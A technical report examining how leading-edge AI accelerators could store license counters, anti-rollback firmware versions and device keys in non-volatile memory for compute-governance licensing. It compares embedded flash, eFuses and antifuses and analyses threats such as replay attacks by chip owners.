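# Non-volatile storage for counters and keys on leading-edge chips

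## What a chip has to remember when the power is off

Non-volatile memory, such as the flash memory in a phone, keeps its contents without power. Many small chips have some of their own. The chip in a bank card, for example, uses it to store secret keys. AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models in data centers, have very little. This normally causes no trouble, because an accelerator loads its programs and data afresh each time it starts. It would be a problem under proposals for the chip itself to enforce a limit on its use, because the owner could lift any limit that a restart erases.

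Offline licensing is one such proposal. A license is a signed message that permits a chip to do a stated amount of work. In the version that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the license unlocks a set number of operations, the chip counts them, and when they run out it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another license. Intel already sells a related commercial product, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor. For AI chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licenses. The issuer could then halt large training runs on hardware already in use by withholding renewals, which the paper compares to a pause button. A smuggled chip would also shut down or slow down once its license ran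 out.

The chip needs no live connection to the issuer, which suits data centers that keep their machines off the internet. Without that connection, the chip has to keep its own record of used licenses. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents when the power is off, and the owner can cut the power at any time. If the record is stored there, the owner can reuse a license by switching the chip off and on.

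### Four items to store

**Device keys.** Each chip needs a private key, a secret number with which it signs statements about itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that chip. A typical private key has 256 or 384 bits and never changes. An owner who read it could load it into another machine, which could then pass for the original chip. The chip also needs a device ID, so that a license can name the one chip it is for. The ID can be public, and the owner has to quote it when asking for a license.

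**The minimum firmware version.** Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads as it starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, a small security processor starts first, from read-only memory inside the chip, and checks a cryptographic signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. Engineers call such a processor the root of trust. The check stops forged firmware, but a genuine old release would still pass it, even if that release has a known flaw or dates from before licensing existed. The chip therefore stores the oldest version it may run and refuses anything older, a defense known as anti-rollback. The stored number rises only when the maker retires a version, perhaps tens of times in the chip's life.

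**The last license used.** The issuer numbers each chip's licenses in rising order. The chip stores the number of the last license it accepted and takes only higher numbers, so each license requires one write. The number of writes depends on how many clock cycles each license allows. The sample license in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) allows 10¹⁵. At 2.4 gigahertz, the peak clock AMD lists for its MI455X accelerator, that license would last 4.8 days, and a chip running continuously for five years would use about 380 of them.

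**The usage meter** counts the work the chip has done. Five years at 2.4 gigahertz come to 3.8 × 10¹⁷ cycles, which fits in 59 bits, so the difficulty is not size but how often the chip has to save the count. If the chip copies the meter to non-volatile memory once an hour, the interval O'Gara and colleagues give as an example, an owner can cut the power after 59 minutes and those minutes go uncounted, because the meter resumes from the last saved value. The owner loses little by the interruption, since training programs regularly save their own progress to disk. A capacitor could hold enough charge for one last save as the power fails, though an owner who controls the board may be able to disconnect it. The chip could instead add an hour to the stored value at every start. That removes the gain from cheating, but an honest operator then loses up to an hour of allowance with each crash. Saving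 every minute cuts that loss to a minute, but requires 2.6 million writes over five years instead of 44,000.

The figures in the table are for five years of continuous running, longer than the roughly three-year accelerator lifetime that O'Gara and colleagues assume. The bit counts are for ordinary binary numbers in rewritable memory.

| Stored item | Bits | Writes in five years | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
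| Device keys | 256 to 384 per key | 1 | Yes |
| Minimum firmware version | 5 or 6 (32 to 64 steps) | Tens | No |
| Last license used | 9 | One per license, here about 380 | No |
| Usage meter | 59 | 44,000 if hourly, 2.6 million if every minute | No |

Everything in the table except the keys can be stored as a monotonic counter, a number that can increase but never decrease. Even the meter can be stored this way. A chip's remaining allowance shrinks as it works, but the chip can store the total work it has ever done and compare that with the total its licenses have ever permitted, and both totals only increase.

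Commercial accelerators already do part of this. NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 chip lists rollback protection, from which Petrie infers that the product has secure non-volatile memory for the minimum version. NVIDIA has not published how much room that memory has for other data. Unlike the minimum version, the license record and the meter are new requirements and need frequent writes.

### The owner as attacker

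Chip security has mostly served to protect a device's user against somebody else, such as a thief or the author of malicious software. Under licensing, the user is the one with a reason to break the mechanism. The owner of a licensed accelerator

- holds it for years, with nobody watching;
- controls its power, and can cut it at any chosen instant or disturb the voltage to make a circuit misbehave;
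- controls the board, and so can tap the wires between components, or unsolder a memory chip, copy it and rewrite it;
- decides which messages and which firmware files reach the chip, and can keep every old one.

This owner cannot forge a digital signature, which is a safe assumption as long as the issuer and the maker guard their keys. The owner also cannot cheaply read or change bits inside the processor die. Doing so takes money and skill, but O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are both getting cheaper.

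The importance of an attack depends on how many chips it can compromise. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that one compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of a controlled system, whereas evading rules on AI development would take a large number. Licensing is mainly meant to prevent the second kind of evasion. A laboratory attack that takes weeks per chip therefore does limited damage to licensing, but a cheap change to the circuit board defeats it when repeated ten thousand times.

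A sealed enclosure would take some of these powers away from the owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes one that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects tampering. But much of the research on such defenses concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and adapting it to chips that draw hundreds of watts may take substantial work. Electronic sensors also stop working without power, unless the enclosure has a battery. Without an enclosure, it is prudent to assume that the owner can read and rewrite any ordinary memory outside the die.

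### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Stored data can have three separate protections. Secrecy means the owner cannot read it. Integrity means the owner cannot alter it without the chip detecting the change. Freshness means the data is the latest version, not an old copy.

Cryptography supplies secrecy and integrity even for data in memory that the owner controls. The chip encrypts the data with a key that never leaves the die, and attaches a signature or a similar code that only a holder of the key can compute. Freshness is another matter. Suppose that a chip keeps its license record, sealed in this way, in a flash chip on the board:

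1. The record reads "last license used: 40". The owner cannot read it, but copies the sealed bits exactly as they stand.
2. The owner supplies license 41. The chip accepts it, writes a new sealed record that reads "41", does the permitted work and stops.
3. The owner cuts the power, writes the saved copy over the new record and restarts the chip. The chip checks the seal, finds it valid, reads "40" and accepts license 41 again.

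The owner can repeat the last two steps for as long as the hardware lasts, so a single license gives unlimited use. This is a replay attack, in which an attacker restores an old but authentic copy of stored data or reuses an old message. The owner doesn't need to break a cipher or forge anything, because the chip wrote the old record itself and the record's seal stays valid. Petrie makes the same point about signing the license record. Loading an old, genuine firmware release is also a replay attack.

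Putting a date or a version number in the record does not help, because after a restart the chip has nothing to compare it with. A clock would need a battery, which the owner can disconnect. The chip needs a reference that the owner cannot reset to an earlier value. One option is a monotonic counter inside the die. The other is a remote party that keeps the record for the chip. The chip sends that party a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it, so an old reply, which contains an old nonce, fails the check.

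Unlike counters, keys never change, so an old copy is as good as a new one. But keys must stay secret, and encrypting one requires another key. The chip must either store the last key in that chain unencrypted inside the die or regenerate it there.

### Manufacturing terms

Chip factories process thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. An accelerator is a package of several dies. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it usually has one or more logic dies that do the computing, with stacks of fast memory beside them. That memory is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power is off. The largest possible logic die measures about 850 square millimeters. On-die storage is on the same piece of silicon as the processor, while off-die storage is on another piece, in the package or on the board.

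A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Node names such as "7 nanometers" once matched a real dimension but are now labels. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has a 7-nanometer process, N+3, whose closest wires are 32.5 nanometers apart. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a spacing of 36 nanometers in the Intel processors now shipping on 18A, nominally a 1.8-nanometer process. However, N+3's transistor density only matches that of N6, a member of the 7-nanometer family at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. "Leading-edge" here means nodes of about 7 nanometers and below.

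The factory forms each pattern on the wafer by projecting light from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one step. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, making them often costs tens of millions of dollars, and a mistake found afterwards also causes months of delay. A type of memory that needs extra masks adds steps to the processing of every wafer, even if the memory takes up only a tiny part of each die.

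The factory first builds the transistors in the surface of the silicon, at temperatures that can reach about 1,000 °C. It then lays the wiring on top, usually more than ten layers of metal with insulation between them. The wiring tolerates only about 400 °C, so anything the factory adds among the wires has to form below that temperature, but building there leaves the transistors largely undisturbed.

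A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. Core transistors, which do the computing, have the thinnest insulator and run at less than 1 volt. Input/output transistors, which handle signals entering and leaving the chip, have a thicker insulator and withstand higher voltages, commonly 1.2 to 1.8 volts on recent nodes and up to 3.3 volts on older ones. The difference matters for storage because writing a non-volatile bit often takes several volts.

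The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance, C = kε₀A/t, where A is the gate's area, t is the insulator's thickness, ε₀ is a physical constant and k is a property of the insulating material. For decades manufacturers maintained that control by thinning the insulator, which was silicon dioxide, until it was little more than a nanometer thick and current leaked through it. They then switched to the high-k metal gate, which replaced the silicon dioxide with a hafnium-based insulator and the silicon gate with a metal one. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9 and hafnium-based insulators have a k of about 20, so a hafnium layer can be five times as thick for the same capacitance. Many manufacturers made this change at about the 28-nanometer generation.

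The channel's shape changed next. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin fin that stands up from the surface, and the gate wraps around three sides. In the newest design, gate-all-around, the gate encloses the channel completely. TSMC's 2-nanometer process uses this design, and AMD uses the process in the MI455X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

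### The nodes of current accelerators

The main accelerators of 2026 all have leading-edge logic dies. The processes below for chips that cloud companies design for themselves come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). NVIDIA itself names the process for its Blackwell Ultra.

| Accelerator | Process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | TSMC 4NP (4 nm class) | NVIDIA |
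| NVIDIA Rubin | TSMC N3P (3 nm class) | Epoch AI |
| AMD MI455X | TSMC 2 nm and 3 nm | AMD |
| Google Ironwood | TSMC N3P | Tom's Hardware |
| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC 3 nm | Tom's Hardware |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | TSMC 3 nm | Tom's Hardware |
| Meta MTIA, 300 series onward | Reportedly TSMC 3 nm | Tom's Hardware |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | Epoch AI |

Huawei's older Ascend 910C, still in production, is also a 7-nanometer-class chip. Accounts differ on who makes it. Tom's Hardware lists SMIC, while Epoch AI cites reports that many of the logic dies came from TSMC. Among NVIDIA's largest data-center chips in Tirumala and Wong's (2024) list, the most recent one made on a process older than the 7-nanometer class is Volta, a 12-nanometer design from 2017.

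## Why flash memory is not built into chips below about 28 nanometers

Flash memory could hold all four items that a licensed chip must store. It is rewritable, it keeps its contents for ten years or more without power, and a factory can build it on the same die as the processor, where the owner cannot easily reach it. Bank cards and car engine controllers use this kind of flash, called embedded flash. Microchip (2023) rates one 28-nanometer version for more than 100,000 writes, enough for a usage meter to save hourly for five years. To save every minute, the chip could spread the writes over about 26 locations.

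Manufacturers sell embedded flash only on processes of about 28 nanometers and above, however, several generations behind the logic dies of current accelerators.

### How a flash cell works

A flash cell is a transistor that stores electrons between its gate and its channel. A floating-gate cell stores them in the floating gate, a piece of silicon surrounded by insulator. A second gate above it, the control gate, connects to the wiring. A charge-trap cell replaces the floating gate with a layer of silicon nitride and stores the electrons in defects in the nitride.

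1. To write, the chip puts a high voltage on the control gate. Electrons pass from the channel into the storage layer through a thin film of silicon dioxide, the tunnel oxide. In some designs they tunnel, a quantum effect in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. In others, a current along the channel first accelerates the electrons until some have enough energy to go over the barrier.
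2. To erase, the chip usually applies a high voltage in the other direction, and the electrons tunnel out.
3. To read, the chip uses the fact that stored electrons repel those in the channel. A written cell therefore needs a higher gate voltage before it conducts. That voltage is the cell's threshold. The chip applies a voltage between the written and erased thresholds and checks whether current flows.

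*Charge Trap Transistors (CTT)* (Khan, 2019) gives the size of the shift as ΔV = Q/C, where Q is the stored charge and C is the capacitance between that charge and the control gate. Suppose a written cell holds 1,000 electrons and C is 0.08 femtofarads. The charge is then 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ coulombs, so the threshold rises by 2 volts. If it rises from 1 volt to 3, the chip can read the cell by applying 2 volts to the control gate.

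### Why the tunnel oxide has to stay thick

This cell would read correctly until it had lost about half its electrons. But a memory contains many cells, some worse than average, and the chip has to read them all quickly even when hot. A designer might therefore allow a loss of only 10% in ten years. That is 100 electrons in 3,650 days, or about one every five weeks, which is a current of 5 × 10⁻²⁶ amperes.

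Erasing still has to be fast. Microchip's 28-nanometer cells erase in four milliseconds. Removing 1,000 electrons in that time takes an average current of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ amperes, about 800 billion times the permitted leak. A high voltage makes this possible by narrowing the barrier the electrons must cross. With no voltage applied, only the thickness of the oxide keeps the electrons from leaking out.

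For a low voltage, the chance that an electron gets through the oxide on one attempt is roughly

T ≈ exp(−2t√(2mφ)/ħ)

where t is the thickness, φ is the height of the energy barrier (about 3.1 electronvolts between silicon and silicon dioxide), m is the electron's effective mass in the oxide (about 0.4 of its ordinary mass) and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With these values, every 0.2 nanometers taken off the oxide lets through about ten times as many electrons.

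Logic could tolerate much of this leakage because a leaky transistor wastes power but still switches. A flash cell would lose its data almost at once if its oxide were as thin as the last silicon dioxide used in logic transistors, which was little more than a nanometer thick.

Manufacturers have kept the tunnel oxides of floating-gate cells at roughly 8 to 10 nanometers while the logic around them shrank, although by the formula alone 5 or 6 nanometers would hold the charge for ten years. The cells need the extra thickness because each write damages the oxide slightly and leaves defects that electrons can hop between to cross it. A floating gate conducts, so a single path through these defects can drain all its charge. Charge-trap cells can use somewhat thinner oxides because electrons caught in nitride hardly move sideways, so a defect drains only those close to it.

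### High voltages on a low-voltage chip

Tunneling fast enough to write or erase takes about 1 volt per nanometer of oxide, so a tunnel oxide 8 to 10 nanometers thick needs 8 to 10 volts across it. Only about two-thirds of the control gate's voltage falls across that oxide, so the chip has to generate some 12 to 15 volts, while core transistors run at less than 1 volt. Designs that accelerate the electrons first can use less, and Khan cites up to about 10 volts for embedded flash.

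The chip makes these voltages with a charge pump, a chain of capacitors that passes charge along and adds at most the supply voltage at each stage. To reach 12 volts, an ideal pump needs six stages with a 1.8-volt supply and 14 with a 0.8-volt supply. Real pumps need more because they lose some voltage at every stage.

The transistors that switch the pump's output onto the cells need thick gate insulators and long channels to withstand its voltage. Their size depends on that voltage, so they stay large when the rest of the chip shrinks. They add a modest amount of area to a memory of several megabytes, but in a thousand-bit memory the pump and switches would take up far more area than the cells.

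High-voltage transistors can share a die with FinFETs, at least at 16 nanometers. TSMC completed reliability tests in 2025 on a 16-nanometer high-voltage process for the chips that drive phone displays. Display makers buy those chips in large numbers, which gave TSMC a reason to develop the process.

### Metal gates and fins

The move to high-k metal gates, at about the 28-nanometer generation, made flash harder to add to the manufacturing sequence. The factory usually makes temporary silicon gates, polishes the wafer flat, dissolves the temporary gates and fills the gaps with metal. A floating-gate cell has two stacked gates, so it is taller than the logic transistors and the polishing would cut into it. Growing the cell's thick oxides also takes heat, which can alter the logic transistors. Any such change is expensive for customers, who build their chips from libraries of circuits already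 tested on the unmodified process. Microchip advertises that its flash on GlobalFoundries' 28-nanometer process leaves those designs unaffected.

Metal gates made embedded flash harder to build, but manufacturers found ways around the polishing problem, for example by sinking the memory area below the surrounding silicon. GlobalFoundries' process and the TSMC process used for a Renesas car controller both have high-k metal gates. The analysis firm TechInsights took the controller apart, and its *Renesas R7F702301BEBBA-C TSMC 28nm eFlash Memory Floorplan Analysis* records 8 megabytes of charge-trap flash on the die.

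Transistors next moved to fins, which are harder to use with floating-gate cells than with charge-trap cells. A floating-gate cell needs a separate conductor, insulated on all sides, between the control gate and the channel, and this structure is difficult to wrap over a fin. IEEE CAS's *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications* puts the limit for floating gates at the 28-nanometer node because of their structure, but says charge-trap flash may be able to continue on fins. A charge-trap layer is a film on the surface of the silicon, so it can follow that surface over a fin. It also survives the swap from temporary to metal gates, according to Renesas (2016).

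Electric fields concentrate at sharp edges, so the oxide at the tip of a transistor's fin is under more stress during a write than the oxide on its sides, and it wears out sooner. Renesas reduced this stress by raising the write voltage in steps.

### Extra masks and who would pay for them

Adding flash to a logic chip requires extra patterning steps for the storage layer, the second gate, the thick oxides and the high-voltage transistors. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* (2018), Sam Geha, who ran the memory division of the chipmaker Cypress, said flash needed 8 to 13 extra masks at 40 nanometers and 9 to 18 at 28. STMicroelectronics, which makes car microcontrollers, has put the number at 15 to 20. The count depends on the design and on what the seller includes. Microchip's cell on the GlobalFoundries process adds only 10, including those for a set of 5-volt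 transistors.

Even 10 extra masks are a lot for a chip that needs little storage. On a logic process with 80 masks, they would add an eighth to the patterning steps.

The buyers who normally pay for new processes did not need flash on the chip. Phone processors have long been among the first products on each new node and among the largest in volume. A phone needs many gigabytes of storage, far more than fits on a processor die, so phone makers buy separate flash chips. The processor can boot from those. AI accelerators also load their software from outside the chip.

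That left microcontrollers, the small self-contained computers in appliances and cars, and most of them did not need a new node. Jim Handy, an analyst whom Semiconductor Engineering quoted in 2018, expected the bulk of microcontrollers to ship on processes of 130 nanometers or larger, where embedded flash works well. Carmakers did want faster controllers, but they also wanted parts that survive 150 °C and almost never fail. Vipin Tiwari of SST, the Microchip subsidiary that licenses flash designs to factories, said in the same article that 16/14-nanometer FinFET processes cost much more than 28-nanometer planar ones. Tiwari thought that if a FinFET flash process qualified by 2022, cars might use it in 2026, so a company would have had to fund the work for most of a decade before selling anything.

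By 2023 the industry broadly expected embedded flash to stop at 28 or 22 nanometers. Yole Group's *emerging NVMs reaffirm their potential* attributes this to economic barriers and says explicitly that the cause is not a limit on shrinking the cell.

### The FinFET flash that Renesas built

In December 2016, Renesas announced the first charge-trap flash cells on fins, made in the laboratory for the 16/14-nanometer generation, although Geha said of embedded flash cells in 2018, "You cannot integrate them with finFETs." The Renesas cells withstood 250,000 cycles of writing and erasing, and could then hold their data for at least ten years. The fins helped in some respects. Tsuda, Kawashima and colleagues (2017) reported in *First Demonstration of FinFET Split-Gate MONOS* that thresholds varied little from cell to cell, because a gate that wraps around the channel controls it better.

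The more cells a memory array has, the further its worst cells lie from the average, and the chip has to read those too, so good individual cells do not guarantee a good memory. Silicon Semiconductor's *Renesas achieves large-scale memory operation in fin-shaped MONOS flash memory* describes this variation as the main difficulty in going from single cells to a product. Renesas had a large array working a year after the first announcement. Renesas (2017) reported ten years' retention at 160 °C after repeated writing, and planned 16/14-nanometer microcontrollers with more than 100 megabytes of flash for around 2023.

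No such product appears to have reached the market, and the company's later statements suggest why. When it announced a 22-nanometer test chip, Renesas (2022) argued that MRAM has the advantage over flash below 22 nanometers because it fits the existing logic process and needs fewer extra masks. MRAM stores bits magnetically among the wiring layers. Renesas then put MRAM into products. TechInsights' *Renesas RA8P1 Integrates MRAM, Elevating Edge AI* (2025) describes one, a microcontroller made on TSMC's 22-nanometer process with up to a megabyte of MRAM. Renesas has not said publicly that it abandoned FinFET flash, or that the arrays failed some later test. Most likely, the cells worked but Renesas chose MRAM because it was cheaper.

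### Embedded flash on sale in 2026

At 28 nanometers, embedded flash is still a live business with new products:

- Renesas added a 28-nanometer car controller to its range in March 2026, as TechInsights' *Renesas RH850/U2C* (2026) reports. It has up to 8 megabytes of on-chip flash, according to Design & Reuse.
- SST and the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC released a new floating-gate design for production in January 2026. Microchip's *SST and UMC Announce Immediate Availability of 28nm SuperFlash® Gen 4* (2026) gives it more than 100,000 write cycles and over ten years' retention at 125 °C, with significantly fewer extra masks than other 28-nanometer metal-gate versions.
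- TSMC listed 28-nanometer embedded flash among its automotive processes in its 2024 annual report.

In 2018 Semiconductor Engineering described 22 nanometers as the next step for flash, because the 22-nanometer process is a scaled version of the 28-nanometer one. Flash at 22 nanometers does not seem to have become a regular product. In embedded world's trade-fair listing *Superflash embedded flash memory*, SST advertises flash only for processes from 500 nanometers down to 28. SemiWiki reports that TSMC is replacing embedded flash with MRAM and another memory built in the wiring layers. SST has meanwhile begun working with the packaging company Deca to supply flash as a separate die. Microchip's *Deca and SST Announce Strategic Collaboration* (2025) presents this die as a component for packages that combine several dies.

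Embedded flash is therefore "unavailable" to a company ordering an accelerator today, since no manufacturer appears to offer it on the process the company would use. But the word goes too far if it means that no one could build embedded flash, at least at 16 nanometers.

### Floating gates without extra masks

A designer can make a floating gate on an ordinary logic process, with no added masks, by joining the gates of two or more standard transistors and connecting them to nothing else. The joined gate stores the charge. One of the transistors, much larger than the others, serves as a capacitor through which the circuit can raise or lower the gate's voltage. The cell is many times larger than a normal flash cell, but the extra area hardly matters for a few hundred bits.

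Researchers at the University of Minnesota built cells of this kind on a standard 65-nanometer process, using input/output transistors with a 5-nanometer oxide. Even that oxide was thin for long storage, and their design included a way to refresh selected rows of the memory. Refreshing requires power, which a chip on a shelf does not have.

This approach does not work on newer nodes, because their input/output transistors run at lower voltages and have thinner oxide. The oxide in a 1.8-volt transistor is typically about 3 nanometers thick. By the tunneling formula, thinning the oxide from 5 nanometers to 3 increases leakage about ten billion times, so a cell that could have held its data for 10,000 years would lose it in about half a minute. The hafnium layer that newer processes add on top of the oxide is a poor remedy because, as Khan describes, missing oxygen atoms in it trap electrons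 and make the threshold voltage drift.

### Physical and economic limits

The tunnel oxide can't be thinned past a physical limit, so writing requires a high voltage. Both constraints apply at every node, including those where flash sells well. They explain why flash gained little from shrinking, but not why it stopped at 28 nanometers. Renesas's 16-nanometer arrays are good evidence that the main obstacle at that node was cost.

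At the nodes used for current accelerators, the tight spacing within transistors and between them adds a harder constraint. Fins in the 7-nanometer generation stand about 30 nanometers apart, center to center. A charge-trap stack of oxide, nitride and oxide might be 15 nanometers thick, so two of them, on the facing sides of neighboring fins, would overfill the gap even before the factory added any gate metal. Removing every second fin in the memory area would make room. Gate-all-around transistors are harder to adapt because their channels are thin sheets stacked roughly 10 nanometers apart. The factory fixes that spacing when it grows the layers across the whole wafer, so it cannot widen the gap for the memory alone. Flash on such a die would probably need its own region of older-style transistors, which would add yet more masks.

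A manufacturer might still solve these problems for a large enough customer, but an accelerator designer is unlikely to be that customer because its chips need so little flash. The car controller with 8 megabytes of flash spreads the cost of the extra masks over 67 million bits, while the four items that a licensed accelerator has to store total about 500 bits. At Microchip's cell size of 0.05 square micrometers, those bits would occupy 25 square micrometers of a die that can measure 850 square millimeters, and every wafer would still need all the extra masks.

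## Fuses and antifuses: memory that can be written once

Leading-edge chips do have a simpler kind of non-volatile memory, which stores a bit by damaging a tiny structure on the die instead of trapping charge. The damage remains when the power is off. Engineers call this one-time-programmable (OTP) memory because the chip can change each bit only once. The two main types are eFuses, which conduct until writing breaks them, and antifuses, which insulate until writing makes them conduct.

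Neither an eFuse nor an antifuse needs an extra mask, because both are built from parts that every logic process already makes. An eFuse is a narrow strip of gate material or wiring, and an antifuse is an ordinary transistor, so the designer can add their shapes to the existing masks.

OTP memory also has buyers, which flash on these processes lacked. Chip companies use it to store serial numbers, settings that fine-tune circuits, and repair information. A large chip usually has some defective rows in its SRAM, the fast volatile memory beside the logic, and must store a record of which spare rows replace them. eMemory (2026), a Taiwanese company that designs antifuse memory, estimates that a chip with a gigabyte of SRAM needs 240 to 320 kilobits of OTP memory for factory repairs alone. The roughly 500 bits that licensing requires would add little to that, although counters take more space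 in memory that cannot be rewritten.

### How current opens an eFuse

Electrons flowing through a metal push its atoms along slightly. If the current is dense enough and the metal hot enough, atoms move and the wire eventually breaks. This is electromigration, and chip designers normally work to prevent it. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, described what they called its first positive use. Their fuse, developed at IBM and Infineon, was a strip of polysilicon, the form of silicon then used for transistor gates, coated with cobalt silicide, a compound that conducts well. A narrow link 1.2 micrometers long joined two wider ends. Writing a bit took four steps:

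1. A transistor in series with the link switched on for 200 microseconds and let through about 10 milliamperes from a 3.3-volt supply.
2. The current heated the link to roughly 850 °C. The link's resistance was then 360 ohms, so the heating power, I²R, was 36 milliwatts.
3. Cobalt atoms moved toward the positive end, leaving almost none near the negative end.
4. The link cooled, and its resistance settled at several million ohms, up from about 120 before the write.

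Moving atoms do not open a gap by themselves. If each part of the link gained atoms as fast as it lost them, nothing would change. The flow of atoms through a unit of area is

J = NDZ\*qE/kT, with D = D₀ exp(−Eₐ/kT)

where N is the number of metal atoms per unit volume, D is the rate at which they diffuse, Z\*q is their effective charge, E is the electric field, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to move, and D₀ is a constant of the material. A gap opens wherever more atoms leave than arrive.

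Because D depends exponentially on temperature, a temperature difference is enough to cause this. If Eₐ is 1 electronvolt, atoms diffuse about a thousand times as fast at 850 °C as at 400 °C. The IBM and Infineon design had a large negative end so that it would stay cool. Atoms moved out of the hot link, and few came from the cool end to replace them. When the researchers reversed the current, the gap appeared at the opposite end, which is strong evidence that electromigration, not melting, caused the gap.

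The polysilicon underneath also helped move the cobalt. At 850 °C it conducts well enough to keep the current flowing after the cobalt has begun to leave. A stronger pulse instead ruptured the link within 1 to 5 microseconds, usually in the middle.

High-k metal gates ended this design by removing the polysilicon layer it needed. *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) describes how chipmakers turned to metal fuses, which TechInsights first saw in an Intel 32-nanometer processor from about 2009. A metal link can sit in the wiring directly above the transistor that writes it, so the pair takes up only the transistor's area. Intel's 32-nanometer cell, described in *High-Density 3-D Metal-Fuse PROM featuring 1.37um2 1T1R Bit Cell*, used this arrangement and took one microsecond to write at 2 volts.

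### Why eFuse cells stay large

Each eFuse needs a transistor that can carry the full write current. A modern transistor passes very roughly 1 milliampere per micrometer of width, so a write current of 10 milliamperes requires a width of about 10 micrometers. Designers fold that width into parallel strips. With strips 0.1 micrometers apart, the transistor covers about 1 square micrometer, close to the areas that chipmakers have published. An SRAM cell on a 3-nanometer process covers 0.021 square micrometers, according to eMemory, so nearly 50 would fit in the same space.

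Newer transistors pass only somewhat more current per unit of width, so the fuse cell shrinks far less than the logic around it. Thinner links have reduced the current needed only modestly, and Intel's fuses on Intel 4, a leading-edge process, still take tens of milliamperes.

Lowering the write voltage makes the cell even larger, because a transistor passes less current at a lower voltage. *A High-Density Metal-Fuse Technology* (Kulkarni, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes two cells that Intel offered on its 22-nanometer process. One needs 2.2 volts and covers 2.05 square micrometers, while the other needs only 1.6 volts but covers 16.4, eight times as much. The larger cell's advantage is that a simple charge pump can write it from the chip's own 1-volt supply.

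*A High Output Power 1V Charge Pump and Power Switch* (Hutchins, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage charge pump built for Intel 4 that produces 1.6 to 2.1 volts from a supply of about 1 volt. The design avoids thick-insulator transistors, which do not suit a process tuned for fast logic. When the pump delivers little current, its second stage can overshoot to about 3 volts and damage the thin-insulator transistors, so a feedback circuit limits the output voltage. One pump can serve about 48,000 fuses.

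eMemory gives a much higher write current for eFuses at advanced nodes, 100 to 150 milliamperes, delivered through wiring with less than 2 ohms of resistance. The company sells the competing technology, and Intel's measured figure is better evidence, at least for Intel's design. But the complaint behind eMemory's figure is reasonable. The wide wires that carry the write current take space from the wires that feed the logic, which is one reason eFuse memories rarely exceed tens of kilobits.

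Cell size hardly matters for licensing. Even at 16.4 square micrometers each, 500 fuses would cover 8,200 square micrometers, about 0.001% of the largest possible die.

### How a blown link can reconnect

A blown eFuse can also revert to reading as intact. Khan explains that the electromigration that opens a link can later close it again. If the gap is narrow, some current still crosses it each time the chip reads the bit, and that current can carry atoms back. A wide gap prevents this. In the 2002 fuse, a 1-volt read would drive less than 1 microampere through the blown link, at most a ten-thousandth of the write current.

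Shine Chung (2019), chairman of Attopsemi, which sells its own fuse design, blames regrowth on the way most eFuses break. A strong pulse bursts the link and scatters debris, which can form a new bridge. Chung also presents customer reports about eFuses at 28 nanometers and below. According to these reports, a 4-kilobit memory passed a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C with two cells for every bit, and the fuses could withstand less than a second of reading in their lifetime. The reports come secondhand from a competitor, so they probably describe poor eFuses rather than typical ones.

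Even a one-second limit on total reading time would be tolerable, because a chip can read its fuses once at each start and keep the values in ordinary memory until the power goes off. If each reading takes a microsecond, one second is enough for a million starts.

Attopsemi's alternative stops the write before the link overheats and bursts, so electromigration alone programs the link. Its 22-nanometer cell needs only about 1 milliampere and covers less than 0.8 square micrometers. Chung expected the first test chips on FinFET processes in early 2020.

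### How an antifuse works

An antifuse stores its bit in the gate insulator of a transistor. In a typical cell, one transistor has a thin insulator, and a second, with a thicker insulator, connects the first to the rest of the memory. To write to the cell, the chip puts a high voltage across the thin insulator. The electric field breaks chemical bonds there, leaving defects called traps that electrons can move between. Traps appear at random places until a few of them form a path through the insulator. A surge of current then heats the path and leaves a permanent conducting filament. To read the bit, the chip applies a lower voltage to the gate and checks whether current flows.

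*Embedded OTP Memory Solution Towards 3nm Generation* (Steve Chung, 2024) traces the breakdown of the insulator trap by trap in 28-nanometer transistors. At 2.5 volts, eight traps appeared over 100 seconds before the insulator conducted, while at 4 volts it failed within 6 microseconds. Raising the voltage by 1.5 volts therefore shortened the time to breakdown by a factor of millions. An antifuse would eventually break at a lower voltage, but a factory cannot spend minutes on each bit. The same dependence on voltage protects the unwritten bits, because an insulator lasts for years at the voltages used for logic.

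Most published antifuses need 4 volts or more to write, and this voltage has not fallen as chips' supply voltages have. In Shine Chung's compilation of published results, a GlobalFoundries antifuse needed 4.0 volts at 14 nanometers in 2014, and a 32-kilobit TSMC array needed 5.4 volts at 10 nanometers in 2017. The voltages do not follow a smooth trend because insulators differ between processes.

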